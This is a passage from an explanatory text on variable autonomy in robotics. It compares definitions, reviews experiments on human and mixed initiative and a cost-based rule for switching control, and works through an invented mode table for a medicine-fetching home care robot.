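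The broad meaning of "adjustable" is also the older one. In 1999 the chairs of an artificial intelligence symposium on adjustable autonomy defined it as changing an agent's level of autonomy depending on the situation, and said that either people or machines could start the change. Authors who use the word only for changes made by the operator have narrowed its meaning.

Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2025) made a more recent attempt to tidy up the terms, and divided them differently again. Their paper, *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, covers robots that can both move around and handle objects. They use "adjustable" where only people can change the autonomy level and "sliding" where only the machine can.

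| Term | A person makes the change | The robot makes the change | Either can, or the author does not specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | Valero-Gomez and others; Contreras and colleagues | Lewis and others | The 1999 symposium; Roehr and Shi |
| Adaptive | | Authors who contrast it with "adjustable" | Roehr and Shi |
| Sliding | | Contreras and colleagues | Roehr and Shi |
| Variable | | | Reinmund and colleagues |

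"Adaptable" and "adaptive" are also easy to confuse because they look so alike. Reinmund and colleagues group "adaptable" with "adjustable" in their findings, but elsewhere in the article they contrast the two, apparently writing "adaptable" where they mean "adaptive". If specialists can mix up these words in an article about terminology, a technician reading a manual can too. It is safer to use "variable autonomy" for the general idea and name whoever can start a change of mode.

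### Shared control and traded control

The terms "sharing control" and "trading control" are easier to keep apart. Sheridan and Verplank wrote in 1978 that to share control means "both human and computer are active at the same time", and that to trade control means they are active at different times. The care robot's operator shares control with the robot when she steers while it brakes for obstacles, and trades control when she takes over at a blocked doorway and hands back on the other side.

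Reinmund and colleagues treat traded control as a form of variable autonomy because the level changes each time control passes between the human and the robot. They do not treat shared control as variable autonomy in itself. A robot may work under shared control for an entire task without any change in who does what.

Contreras and colleagues disagree, dividing variable autonomy into "autonomy-changing" systems, whose autonomy level can change during a task, and "autonomy-sharing" systems, in which person and robot work on the task together. ARNA, one robot in their review, handles and transports an object while helping a patient walk, and the patient controls the direction. Contreras and colleagues classify this as variable autonomy, although the autonomy level doesn't have to change. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024), an editorial that introduces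 four research articles, also puts shared control under the same heading as adjustable and sliding autonomy.

A broad heading helps researchers find each other's work but is a poor basis for describing a robot. When Contreras and colleagues searched for papers on mobile manipulators, "shared autonomy" returned 235 results and "variable autonomy" only 24, so a narrow definition would cut off most of the relevant literature. But if the care robot hits someone under traded control, an investigator needs to know whether the operator or the robot was in control and when control last passed between them. Under shared control, both were acting at the moment of impact, so the investigator has to work out what each contributed. The investigator cannot tell which of these questions to pursue from a label that covers both arrangements.

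### How one log supports opposite conclusions

Even if researchers agreed on terms, it would still be unclear what their measurements represent. Different studies in the review used the number of level changes, or the time spent at each level, to measure reliance, trust, interaction efficiency or interaction effectiveness. One used the time spent at each level to measure workload.

An invented log from the care robot shows how much this matters. Suppose the maker gives the operator a new screen at the end of week 1 and wants to know whether the screen helped. The robot makes 14 trips each week, each lasting 30 seconds, including picking up the box. In week 1, the operator often takes over for a few seconds to correct the robot's path. In week 2, the operator takes over on only three trips but drives the whole way on each.

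| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total trip time | 420 s | 420 s |
| Times the operator took over | 12 | 3 |
| Time in teleoperation | 60 s | 90 s |
| Share of trip time in fetching mode | 86% | 79% |

The maker could report that trust in the robot rose, because the operator took control a quarter as often. A critic could use the same log to report that reliance on the robot fell, because it drove itself for a smaller share of the time. The change in efficiency is also uncertain, because week 2 had fewer mode changes to coordinate but the operator spent 50 per cent longer driving. Nobody can judge effectiveness from this table, because it does not record whether the resident got her medicine.

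Using one measure consistently would still leave the cause of a change unclear. Takeovers could have fallen from 12 to three because the operator trusted the robot more, because the care service had given the operator more homes to watch, or because someone had moved an awkward chair out of the hallway.

Autonomy levels can also change with the demands of the job. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of household robots, people playing the robots chose different levels for different jobs. Some moved from full autonomy to semi-autonomy when a job needed more thought or physical ability. For instance, an assistive robot could carry dirty tableware to the sink but could not reach the shelf for the clean tableware. A count of switches alone would not distinguish a switch caused by the height of a shelf from one caused by trust.

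Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting a second kind of evidence. In one reviewed study, Schaefer and others (2016) combined the number of switches with answers to a questionnaire about trust. Anyone who has only a log should report the number of takeovers rather than infer trust from it. An assessor who reads that "trust increased" should ask how many takeovers the claim is based on and why each one happened.

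Safety figures need the same caution. Reinmund and colleagues found that some studies measured safety by the success rate on the main task when the errors they counted were collisions. By that measure, the care robot would be perfectly safe if it never hit anything, even if it stopped in the dark hallway every night and the resident had to walk around it.

### Testing the review's definition

Reinmund and colleagues use ideas that recur in these papers to define variable autonomy as a way for people and robots to interact in which the robot's level of autonomy changes "during operation in response to changes in context". The definition applies no matter who starts the change, so it covers both the systems that other authors call adjustable and those they call adaptive.

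Its main weakness is the word "level". Reinmund and colleagues report the objections to ranking autonomy on a single scale, but still base their definition on such a ranking. Their sample includes systems that do not use separate levels. In one of these, by Lin and Goodrich, the operator of a simulated drone sets limits on where it may fly by itself and for how long. The drone's autonomy clearly varies, but it is hard to say which levels it moves between. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) also treats autonomy as a "continuous and adjustable spectrum".

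If autonomy is defined by levels, whether a robot has variable autonomy can also depend on the scale. Suppose the care robot normally announces every trip, but at night does so only if the resident asks. This change moves the robot from level 7 to level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but does not change its level on Beer and colleagues' scale, because the robot still does the same sensing, planning and acting. Schemes also number their levels differently. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), which compares several schemes, notes that level 1 in one of them is level 0 in most others.

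Replacing "level" with "mode" avoids much of this. The maker can list the modes without ranking them, and an assessor can check whether the robot moved between them. The maker then has to decide how different two behaviors must be to count as separate modes. For the care robot, a night mode with different announcements should probably be listed separately because it changes what the resident knows.

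The words "in response to changes in context" cause a different problem, because designers sometimes plan changes in advance. In Assigned Responsibility, a system Small, Lee and Mann published in 2018, designers divide a task into segments and give each one a level before the robot starts. The robot tracks its progress and changes level as it moves between segments. The care robot would work this way if the operator always drove the last two metres into the bedroom, whatever the conditions there.

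This counts as variable autonomy under the definition only if finishing a step of the task is a change in context. Reinmund and colleagues accept that it is, since they list completing a task among the things that can trigger a change. That reading is reasonable but stretches the word "context". Most people would say that a bag in the hallway is part of the context, but would see arriving at the bedroom door as the robot's progress through the task.

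Excluding planned changes would be worse, because they are often the easiest kind to check for safety. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) include both planned and ad hoc changes when they describe variable autonomy, in which the level of control can change at different points during a task. A maker who prefers the review's wording can get the same result by stating that "context" includes progress through the task and the time of day.

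Even the broadest reading of "context" leaves some changes outside the definition. If a software bug puts the care robot into teleoperation when no operator is connected, the robot has changed mode, but nothing in its surroundings or task called for the change. Reinmund and colleagues describe changes in autonomy as deliberate, which makes sense because they are defining a design strategy. An accident investigator needs a wider category that includes every change of mode, intended or not.

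### Rival definitions

Reinmund and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Chiou and others, in which a variable autonomy system is one where "control can be traded between a human operator and a robot" by switching between levels. This definition covers planned changes because it does not require a particular reason for the switch. But the word "traded" suggests that control passes entirely from one to the other.

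*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) treats "variable" and "adjustable" autonomy as synonyms for the ability to adjust a system's level of autonomy dynamically, anywhere from complete teleoperation to full autonomy. Under this definition, the user can take or give up control of "certain (or all) subsystems". This is useful for robots with several moving parts, because a single level for the whole robot would not show which part the operator was controlling. Contreras and colleagues found that most work on mobile manipulators varies the autonomy of either the base or the arm and leaves the other unchanged.

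Four situations involving the care robot show where the definitions differ. Two of these situations apply only if the maker has given the robot an arm or automatic braking.

| Situation | Chiou and others | Methnani and colleagues | Reinmund and colleagues | Contreras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator takes over at a blocked doorway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator always drives the last two metres, as planned | Yes | Yes, if "dynamically" includes planned changes | Yes, if reaching the bedroom is a change in context | Yes |
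| The operator takes over the arm while the robot keeps driving | Only if the scale has a level for it | Yes | Only if the scale has a level for it | Yes |
| The operator steers for the whole trip and the robot brakes for obstacles | No | No | No | Yes, as shared control |

All four cover the simple takeover, the case most people have in mind. A contract that says only that the robot "has variable autonomy" could still lead to a dispute over any of the other three cases.

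Some definitions also include a benefit. Theodorou and colleagues describe variable autonomy as the ability of robots to vary their level or degree of autonomy to work with people "efficiently". Taken literally, this definition excludes a robot that keeps changing mode at bad moments, which is behavior a safety assessor has to look for. In their survey *Who's in charge here?* (2024), Methnani, Chiou and others warn that poor or untimely changes can lead to errors, conflicts over control, frustration and eventually disuse. A definition for use in accident reports should apply equally to good and bad changes.

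Bradshaw's division between what a robot can do and what it may do works at a finer scale. In a 2004 paper that Reinmund and colleagues summarise, he and others wrote that designers can adjust autonomy through what a robot is able, allowed, or required to do, and through what others think it could plausibly do. *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the gap between ability and permission with a robot that plans its own route but needs authorisation before a safety-critical action with its arm.

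For the care robot, Bradshaw's categories pick out changes that may not appear in a list of modes. A worn wheel reduces what the robot can do. A new rule that it must ask before entering the bathroom changes what it is required to do. An operator who wrongly believes that the robot can cross the edge of a thick rug will leave it alone when it needs help. The robot could be in fetching mode throughout. The categories do not specify who makes a change or why, as Reinmund and colleagues point out, so they cannot replace a definition of variable autonomy. They are more useful as a checklist for describing what each mode contains.

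### Standard vocabularies

ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines a robot as having "a degree of autonomy" and ties autonomy to performing tasks without human intervention. The phrase makes more sense as a description of what the machine can do by design, because if it applied moment by moment, the care robot would stop being a robot whenever the operator drove it. A maker can then use ISO 8373 to show that the product is a robot, but still needs other terms for how its autonomy changes during a trip.

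The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published an ontology for robotics, a formal set of concepts and the relations between them that both people and software can use. The core standard, IEEE 1872, dates from 2015, and IEEE 1872.2 extended it to autonomous robotics in 2021. The core standard treats "fully autonomous", "semi-autonomous", "teleoperated", "remote controlled" and "automated" as roles a robot has while performing a given task, rather than permanent properties of the machine.

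This suits a robot with several modes, because nobody has to choose one role for the whole robot. The care robot is automated when it plays a reminder, fully autonomous when it fetches the box without help, and teleoperated when the operator drives it. However, the roles do not describe the change from one to another. Someone who knows only that the robot was fully autonomous at 8.00 and teleoperated at 8.01 cannot tell whether the operator took control or the robot asked for help.

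### What papers from 2025 and 2026 use

Recent papers show little sign of agreement on any of these definitions. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), on household robots, and *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) both cite the 2024 review, but that is weak evidence that they have adopted its terms. Contreras and colleagues cite it to support the point that various definitions exist, then introduce their own classification.

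Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025) provide the closest match in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, which describes two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. They cite the review alongside work by Chiou, Methnani and Contreras, and define variable autonomy as a robot's ability "to modulate its level of independence" in response to context, workload, mission phase or the robot's condition. The definition includes mission phase, so it covers planned changes. The journal version, *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, keeps this definition.

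Erdogan and colleagues' own experiment shows how loosely people can apply even a good definition. For all 14 requests in a small pilot, participants typed what they wanted removed, the software proposed an ordered list of parts, and the arms moved only after the participant had approved the list. They say that this pattern fits variable autonomy, but approval before every action is a fixed arrangement, at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The system also lets operators take control at any time, and that feature would make its autonomy variable.

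Papers from 2026 add further terms. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system for teams of different robots and uses the term "scalable autonomy". The operator has three levels of control. At the driver level, the operator steers one robot directly. At the task level, the operator sends a robot to a position or starts a ready-made behaviour. At the mission level, the robots carry out the tasks attached to points of interest. The review's definition of variable autonomy would cover this system, but a search for "variable autonomy" might miss the paper.

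Writers agree more about the meaning of "autonomy" itself. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives "without direct external guidance". This definition is close to those in ISO 8373 and Beer and colleagues, and it needs no scale of levels. These few papers are not a survey of the field, but they suggest that a writer can define "autonomy" briefly, while any term for changing autonomy needs a full explanation.

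"Variable autonomy" is the best available term for the general idea, mainly because it does not imply whether the operator or the robot makes the change. The care robot's maker could write: "This robot has variable autonomy. It has four modes. The robot and the operator trade control, so only one of them drives at a time. Some mode changes happen at planned points in a trip and others in response to events." If the maker later added automatic braking to teleoperation, the third sentence would no longer be accurate, because teleoperation would have become shared control. The maker would have to rewrite the description even if the operator's screen and joystick stayed the same.

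## Specifying who changes the autonomy, what changes, when and why

The care robot's maker can now state that the robot has four modes and that it trades control with the operator. The operator would still want to know whether the robot can take control back from her, and an assessor would want to know what happens if the connection drops while the operator is driving. Reinmund and colleagues sort these details into four choices that designers face in any robot with variable autonomy. The last four of the 11 guidelines in their review (8 to 11) match these choices.

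| Choice | Question | Options | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Who can start a change? | The person, the robot or both | 8: Match initiative to context |
| Specificity | What changes? | The whole robot between two extremes (traded), several set modes (discretised), or single functions and limits (granular) | 9: Support specific control modes |
| Flexibility | When does someone decide on the change? | Before the robot starts, while it runs, or both | 10: Enable flexible autonomy changes |
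| Trigger | Why does the change happen? | Something about the task, the operator, the robot itself or its surroundings | 11: Select appropriate triggers |

Reinmund and colleagues argue that the guidelines are not speculative, and cite at least one published system for each of these four. Those systems show that engineers can build what the guidelines recommend, but they do not show that the resulting robots are safer.

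### Who can start a change

Under human initiative, only a person can change the mode, though the robot may ask for a change. In a system by Bush and others, the robot predicted how likely it was to reach its goal and could request a change, which the operator was free to refuse. The robot never changes mode by surprise, but someone has to notice when a change is needed. If the care robot gets stuck behind a chair while its operator is watching another home, the log will record a long period without progress before she takes over.

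Under robot initiative, which Reinmund and colleagues call system initiative, software changes the mode. For example, Doroodgar and others built a learning algorithm that gave each task to the robot or the operator, depending on which it predicted would be more efficient. The operator doesn't have to decide when to change modes, but a change to teleoperation works only if somebody is free and alert enough to drive. People who have been watching passively for a long time tend to lose concentration, so the robot may hand over control when nobody is ready to take it.

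Under mixed initiative, both the robot and the operator can change the mode. Jiang and Arkin's definition, which researchers often cite, requires that each side has the authority "to intervene and seize control". Bush's robot does not meet this definition because it can only request a change. A specification should therefore record who may request each change, who may make it and who may refuse it. Mixed initiative typically fails when the robot and the operator keep taking control from each other.

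Under Guideline 8, designers should weigh human control, efficiency and consistency for the place where the robot will work. Reinmund and colleagues suggest letting the robot initiate changes in autonomy in predictable environments, which most homes are not.

### Experiments on human and mixed initiative

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) provides the most detailed comparison. The robot had two levels of autonomy. In one, the operator drove it with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicked on a destination on a map and the robot drove itself there.

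For mixed initiative, they wrote software that could also change the level. A route planner with an idealised map, free of obstacles and sensor noise, continually works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, *e*, and smooths it over time:

*E*(now) = 0.06 × *e*(now) + 0.94 × *E*(previous)

When the smoothed error, *E*, is large, around 0.07 m/s, the software switches to the other level unless the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving may be backing out of a tight spot. The error cannot exceed 0.1 m/s, so even if the robot has stopped, it takes about 20 consecutive readings to raise *E* from zero past 0.07, and a brief pause does not trigger a switch. Chiou and colleagues chose the 0.06 and the 0.07 by replaying runs from an earlier experiment to find the values that best matched when human operators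 had switched.

The first experiment used a simulated robot in an arena of 11 by 13.5 m. Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, sent the robot from one end to the other and back. In one area, artificial sensor noise hampered the robot's own navigation. In another, the operator had to judge whether the two objects on each of ten cards were the same shape or mirror images. Each person did one run with mixed initiative and one in which only the software could change the level. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the same people's runs under human initiative from the earlier experiment.

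In the second experiment, twelve people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and toys representing victims (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one). They then sketched what they had found on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the robot's laser sensor, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. Each person did one run with teleoperation only, one with human initiative and one with mixed initiative, in varying order.

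| Experiment | Who could change the level | Average time on the route | Workload score (lower is easier) | Changes per run | Changes made by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | None |
| Simulation | Operator and software | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulation | Software | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real robot | Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None | None |
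| Real robot | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | None |
| Real robot | Operator and software | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than human initiative, and operators found it easier. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in collisions was not. However, the operators had done the human-initiative runs seven months earlier, so they had all driven the arena before trying mixed initiative. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes, so it contributed little directly, but it may have helped by letting operators concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

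With the real robot, human initiative clearly beat teleoperation by 38 seconds. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Twelve people are too few to show that the two kinds of initiative perform equally well, but the advantage seen in simulation had disappeared.

Chiou and colleagues blame what they call "conflict for control". Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected only that the robot was no longer heading for its goal, so it switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. Participants said the software was sometimes intrusive and that they felt restricted. Runs in which the software switched modes more often also took longer (correlation 0.68), which could mean that the conflict slowed people down or that the software intervened more for people who were already struggling.

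Reinmund and colleagues rely on the simulation when they cite this work in favour of mixed initiative. The second experiment deserves more weight when choosing for a real home, because it had a better design and a more realistic setting.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) later tried to reduce the conflict by adding information about the operator's state and intentions and ranking the possible reasons for a switch by how critical they were. In simulation, the new software produced fewer conflicts and collisions than Chiou and colleagues' version, but the older software had also done well in simulation. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) examines how much training operators need under human and mixed initiative.

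For the care robot, these results favour letting the robot ask for help and stop by itself, but not letting it take the controls from an operator who is driving.

### What changes

The simplest arrangement is to trade control of the whole robot between manual and autonomous driving. Everyone knows who is driving, but an operator who has not been paying attention may struggle when she gets control back. Cosenzo and others tried to prevent this by repeatedly re-engaging the operator during autonomous periods.

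Discretised control adds modes between the extremes. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes a home robot that can fetch an object under remote control, autonomously on command, or through a combination of the two. In the autonomous mode, the command may come from the remote operator or the person receiving the object, who may be the same person. A specification that gives "the human" initiative is therefore incomplete for a care robot, which has at least a resident and an operator.

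Under granular control, designers or operators widen or narrow what the robot is able, allowed or required to do, rather than choosing from a fixed set of modes. The flight limits on Lin and Goodrich's simulated drone are an example. The care robot's operator could let it drive alone only in the hallway and only until 9 p.m. This gives precise control, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four rooms that the operator can each open or close to the robot, with a choice of two speed limits, already give 32 combinations.

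When a robot has too few modes, operators have to take over more of the task than the problem requires. For example, if the care robot can't get through one doorway and its only mode besides fetching is teleoperation, the operator may end up driving the whole 6 m. Having too many modes makes it unclear which limits were in force when something went wrong.

Guideline 9 favours discretised or granular control because different functions can need different amounts of autonomy. This reasoning is sensible, but Reinmund and colleagues found no study that compared traded with discretised control. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* offers some indirect evidence from a robot with two arms. Under pure teleoperation, the robot rarely completed its tasks because coordinating two arms by hand is hard. It succeeded more often and finished sooner when it handled the precise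 subtasks while the operator identified the target and made the coarse movements. Full automation performed best, but in a calibrated laboratory under predefined conditions, where an intermediate mode has the least to offer.

The construction study also uses separate measures for how the robot and the operator divide the subtasks and for how hard the operator finds the work, which it assesses with a questionnaire. A designer who moves half the subtasks to the robot cannot assume that the operator's workload has halved, because having to keep track of what the robot is doing may make the remaining subtasks harder.

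### When someone decides on the change

In *Assigned responsibility for remote robot operation*, Small, Mann and Lee proposed assigning a mode to each segment of a task in advance. They wanted to share the human operator's load with automated operators and make clear who was responsible for controlling each robot at any time. Driving a robot remotely is demanding because the operator has to make decisions from what the robot relays about itself and its surroundings.

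So that the robot can detect when a segment is over, designers define the end of each one as an observable state of the world, and software continually compares the current state with it. For the care robot, the hallway segment could end when the robot is within 30 cm of the bedroom door. When the states match, the software changes the mode without human approval, so the robot has the initiative even though people made every decision beforehand.

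Small and colleagues later tested the system with a mobile robot on a physical course. According to Reinmund and colleagues' classification, the study compared variable autonomy with fixed levels, and each participant tried every condition. It measured workload with the same questionnaire that Chiou and colleagues used and asked participants which control mode they preferred. It is unclear how the study recruited them. Reinmund and colleagues write that Small and colleagues suggest a lower mental load, but they give no figure, so this finding is weaker than the measured differences in Chiou and colleagues' experiments.

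The stronger argument for deciding in advance is legal and ethical. Designers can state exactly when the robot will use automation, and a regulator can check the plan before the robot operates. The IMO's code for autonomous ships relies on a similar advance description.

A fixed plan fails when something happens that its designers did not foresee. If they assigned the hallway to the robot and a visitor leaves a suitcase there, the plan includes no change in autonomy that would help. The robot waits or repeats the same failed movement, while a capable operator has no authority to step in.

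The alternative is to make every decision while the robot runs. In Erdogan and colleagues' battery-dismantling system, for example, operators can type a new objective partway through a job, and software checks that the revised plan removes the parts in a workable order and includes only objects that are present. But deciding this way makes behaviour harder to predict. An operator may receive control before she is ready, or take it when the robot would have done better.

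In the hybrid approach, Guideline 10's middle option, designers assign modes to some segments beforehand, and the operator or the robot can depart from the plan if the situation changes. This suits the care robot if the specification also states which parts of the plan nobody may change. For example, if the resident agreed only to an operator driving the robot into the bedroom, an operator in a hurry should not be able to let it enter by itself.

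### What prompts a change

A trigger is the event or measurement that prompts a change of mode. Reinmund and colleagues divide triggers into four groups, each of which can mislead a robot in a different way.

| Trigger | Example from the review | How it could mislead the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | De Visser and Parasuraman's system moved from manual to automatic control as the operator had more vehicles to supervise | The operator has ten homes on her screen but only one active robot, so the count overstates her work |
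| Operator | Zhao and others used eye trackers and wristbands to measure stress and mental effort | The operator is stressed by a call from another home, and the robot takes over a task she was doing well |
| System | Ramesh and others combined five "robot vitals", including the error in the robot's estimate of its own position | A wheel slips on a rug, and the robot treats a harmless slip as a serious fault |
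| Environment | A robot switches to manual control when it enters an unfamiliar place | The resident moves the sofa, and the robot no longer recognises the living room |

A system can trigger a change in autonomy through monitoring or error detection. Monitoring triggers the change when a gradual shift in performance passes a threshold, while error detection triggers it only after an outright failure. Monitoring gives the operator more warning but produces more false alarms, as when Chiou and colleagues' software classified reading a sign as poor driving. With error detection, the care robot would ask for help only after hitting the suitcase.

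The groups of triggers overlap. A suitcase in the hallway is an environment trigger if the camera detects it, a system trigger if the robot's speed drops, and a task trigger if the software predicts that the medicine will be late. A specification should therefore give the measurement and its threshold, such as "no forward movement for 10 seconds", because an engineer cannot work out what to test from the name of the group.

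An operator's own judgement can also trigger a change of level, and it varies from person to person. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, people who changed level often under human initiative also tended to do so under mixed initiative seven months later (correlation 0.85). How often they changed level was unrelated to how well they performed. Two operators at a care service could therefore take over the same robot in the same house at very different rates, with neither doing anything wrong.

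Guideline 11 advises choosing triggers case by case, partly because the sensors they need can intrude on people's privacy. Each trigger also adds a part that can fail. If the care robot stops when the camera picture is late, something has to measure the delay, and the maker has to decide what the robot does when that measurement is missing.

### A formal rule for switching

Chiou and colleagues' software reacts to an error without asking whether a switch is worth the trouble. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a rule that weighs the cost of switching against the benefit. It applies to traded control between a person and an automatic controller. The rule works as follows:

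1. At each time step, the person and the controller can each do nothing or act to transfer control.
2. If the person is in charge, control passes only when both act. If the controller is in charge, the person can try to override it alone and succeeds with probability *p*. If the controller requests a handover at the same time, control passes for certain.
3. Each has a running cost while in charge, which covers things like straying from the path and using energy. Acting to transfer control costs *h* for the person, for the attention it takes, and *a* for the controller.
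4. Working backwards from the end of the task, the software calculates the expected remaining cost if the person is in charge next, *V*(person), and if the controller is, *V*(controller).
5. It picks the cheapest option.

When the controller is in charge, there are three options worth comparing:

- Leave it in charge: *V*(controller)
- Override by the person alone: *p* × *V*(person) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(controller) + *h*
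- Agreed handover: *V*(person) + *h* + *a*

Suppose the care robot is approaching the suitcase. The remaining cost is 20 if it carries on and 12 if the operator drives. Taking over costs her 3, and preparing a handover costs the robot 2.

| Chance that an override succeeds (*p*) | Leave the robot in charge | Operator overrides alone | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 20.6 | 17 | Agreed handover |
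| 0.7 | 20 | 17.4 | 17 | Agreed handover |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15.8 | 17 | Override |

An override by the person alone is better than leaving the robot in charge only if her advantage, *V*(controller) − *V*(person), is more than *h*/*p*. It is better than an agreed handover only if that advantage is less than *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only when *p* is above *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 in this example. Below that threshold, designers should not count on the person to step in unprompted. They could make takeovers easier, which lowers *h*, or have the robot ask for help.

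The published theorem does not always agree with this comparison of costs. If the robot's remaining cost were 16 instead of 20 and *p* were 0.3, leaving it in charge would cost 16 and an agreed handover 17, but the theorem's conditions would still call for the handover. An engineer using the rule should compare the three costs directly.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had three seconds to descend to a set height. Over 1,000 runs, their rule had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 per cent lower than when the simulated person was always in charge (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than when the controller always was (45.6). In their conclusion they report reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which their results do not support. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, so at least in this task, switching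 only in response to errors did worse than leaving either side in charge throughout.

The "person" in the test was a second automatic controller, tuned to correct errors faster at greater effort. Its chance of overriding followed a fixed schedule of 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. The rule assumes that the person and the robot have exactly the same goals, that designers can quantify the person's attention, and that a single probability can represent her trust, tiredness and workload. Banik and Hovakimyan accept that *p* would need checking against real operators. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version of the method, relaxes the first assumption by allowing the person's goals to differ somewhat from the robot's.

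Measuring *p* would be difficult too. They propose counting how often the operator overrides the robot when it has not asked for help, but in the rule *p* is the chance that an attempted override succeeds. An operator who never needs to correct a reliable robot would score close to zero, however alert she was, and the software might then send her needless alerts.

The rule also doesn't cover an operator who faints or loses connection. Once the operator is in charge, control can pass to the robot only if she acts, so she would remain in charge indefinitely. A real robot needs a separate default for such failures.

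### The care robot's mode table

The care robot's specification can record all these decisions in a mode table with two parts. The first part describes each mode, including its operating conditions (the places, tasks and circumstances the mode is meant for).

| Mode | Operating conditions | What a person controls | Default on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Resident at home; clock correct | Dose times; whether to take the medicine | If the resident does not respond within 10 minutes, the robot alerts the care service, which phones her |
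| Fetching | Kitchen, hallway and living room; lights on | When to fetch; when to stop | Robot stops, switches on a light, says that it has stopped and alerts the operator |
| Teleoperation | The same rooms and the bedroom; camera delay under 0.2 seconds; operator driving no other robot | Route and speed, up to 0.5 m/s | Robot stops, switches on a light and says that it has stopped |
| Stopped | Any room | When to restart | If the robot has not restarted within 30 minutes of an interrupted trip, a care worker brings the medicine |

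The second part lists every change of mode that the robot permits.

| Permitted change | Who can start it | Trigger | When someone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped to reminding | Robot | Dose time | Beforehand |
| Reminding to fetching | Resident | She asks for the box | While running |
| Reminding to stopped | Robot | No request within 10 minutes | Beforehand |
| Fetching to teleoperation | Operator | Her own judgement | While running |
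| Teleoperation to fetching | Operator | Her own judgement, outside the bedroom | While running |
| Fetching to stopped | Robot, resident or operator | Trip finished, bedroom door reached, no forward movement for 10 seconds, a fault, or a stop command | Beforehand, except for stop commands |
| Teleoperation to stopped | Robot, resident or operator | Trip finished, camera delay of 0.2 seconds or more, or a stop command | Beforehand, except when a person decides to stop |
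| Stopped to fetching or teleoperation | Operator | She has checked the camera picture | While running |

The figures are invented, and a real maker would have to justify them with tests. For instance, the limit on camera delay comes from the robot's speed. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, so the maker would need to show that the operator can still avoid a person's foot at that distance. The maker would also need to test separately whether she can take over quickly enough.

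The robot allows only the changes in the table. It can stop itself at any time, but only a person can set it moving. When a suitcase blocks the hallway, the robot waits 10 seconds in case it is someone walking past, then stops and asks the operator for help. It cannot take control back while she is driving, which avoids the conflict in Chiou and colleagues' second experiment. A robot searching a collapsed building would need the opposite rule for a lost connection, because stopping there could strand it.

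The maker also needs an order of priority for when two people give different commands at once, which the four choices do not settle. For example, the resident might say "stop" just as the operator restarts the robot. For the care robot, a stop command from anyone should override every other command.

An assessor can check the table by following a failure through it. Suppose the connection drops while the operator is driving in the bedroom. The camera delay passes 0.2 seconds, so the robot stops, switches on its light and says that it has stopped. Only the operator can restart it, and she has no connection. After 30 minutes, a care worker sets out with the medicine. The assessor may decide that this resident's medicine can't wait that long, which nobody could have found out from the robot's autonomy level.

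### Two robots with the same level

Suppose a competitor sells a robot that also fetches medicine when the resident asks. Both makers correctly describe fetching as executive control on Beer and colleagues' scale, but their mode tables differ in four places.

| Situation | Care robot | Competitor's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the path | Stops after 10 seconds and asks for help | Keeps trying other routes until its battery runs low |
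| Operator is driving | Only the operator can return the robot to fetching | The robot can also return itself to fetching |
| Connection drops during teleoperation | Stops | Returns to fetching and continues the trip |
| Robot reaches the bedroom | Stops and waits for the operator to drive in | Enters by itself |

If the connection drops while an operator is steering the care robot around the resident's walking frame, the robot stops beside the frame and the medicine is late. The competitor's robot drives on unsupervised and delivers the medicine on time if it detects the frame. The competitor's robot may be the better choice for a resident who stays in bed and needs her dose on the hour. The care robot is probably better for one who walks unsteadily down the hallway at night, provided it does not stop where she could trip over it.

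## Checking that a person can take over

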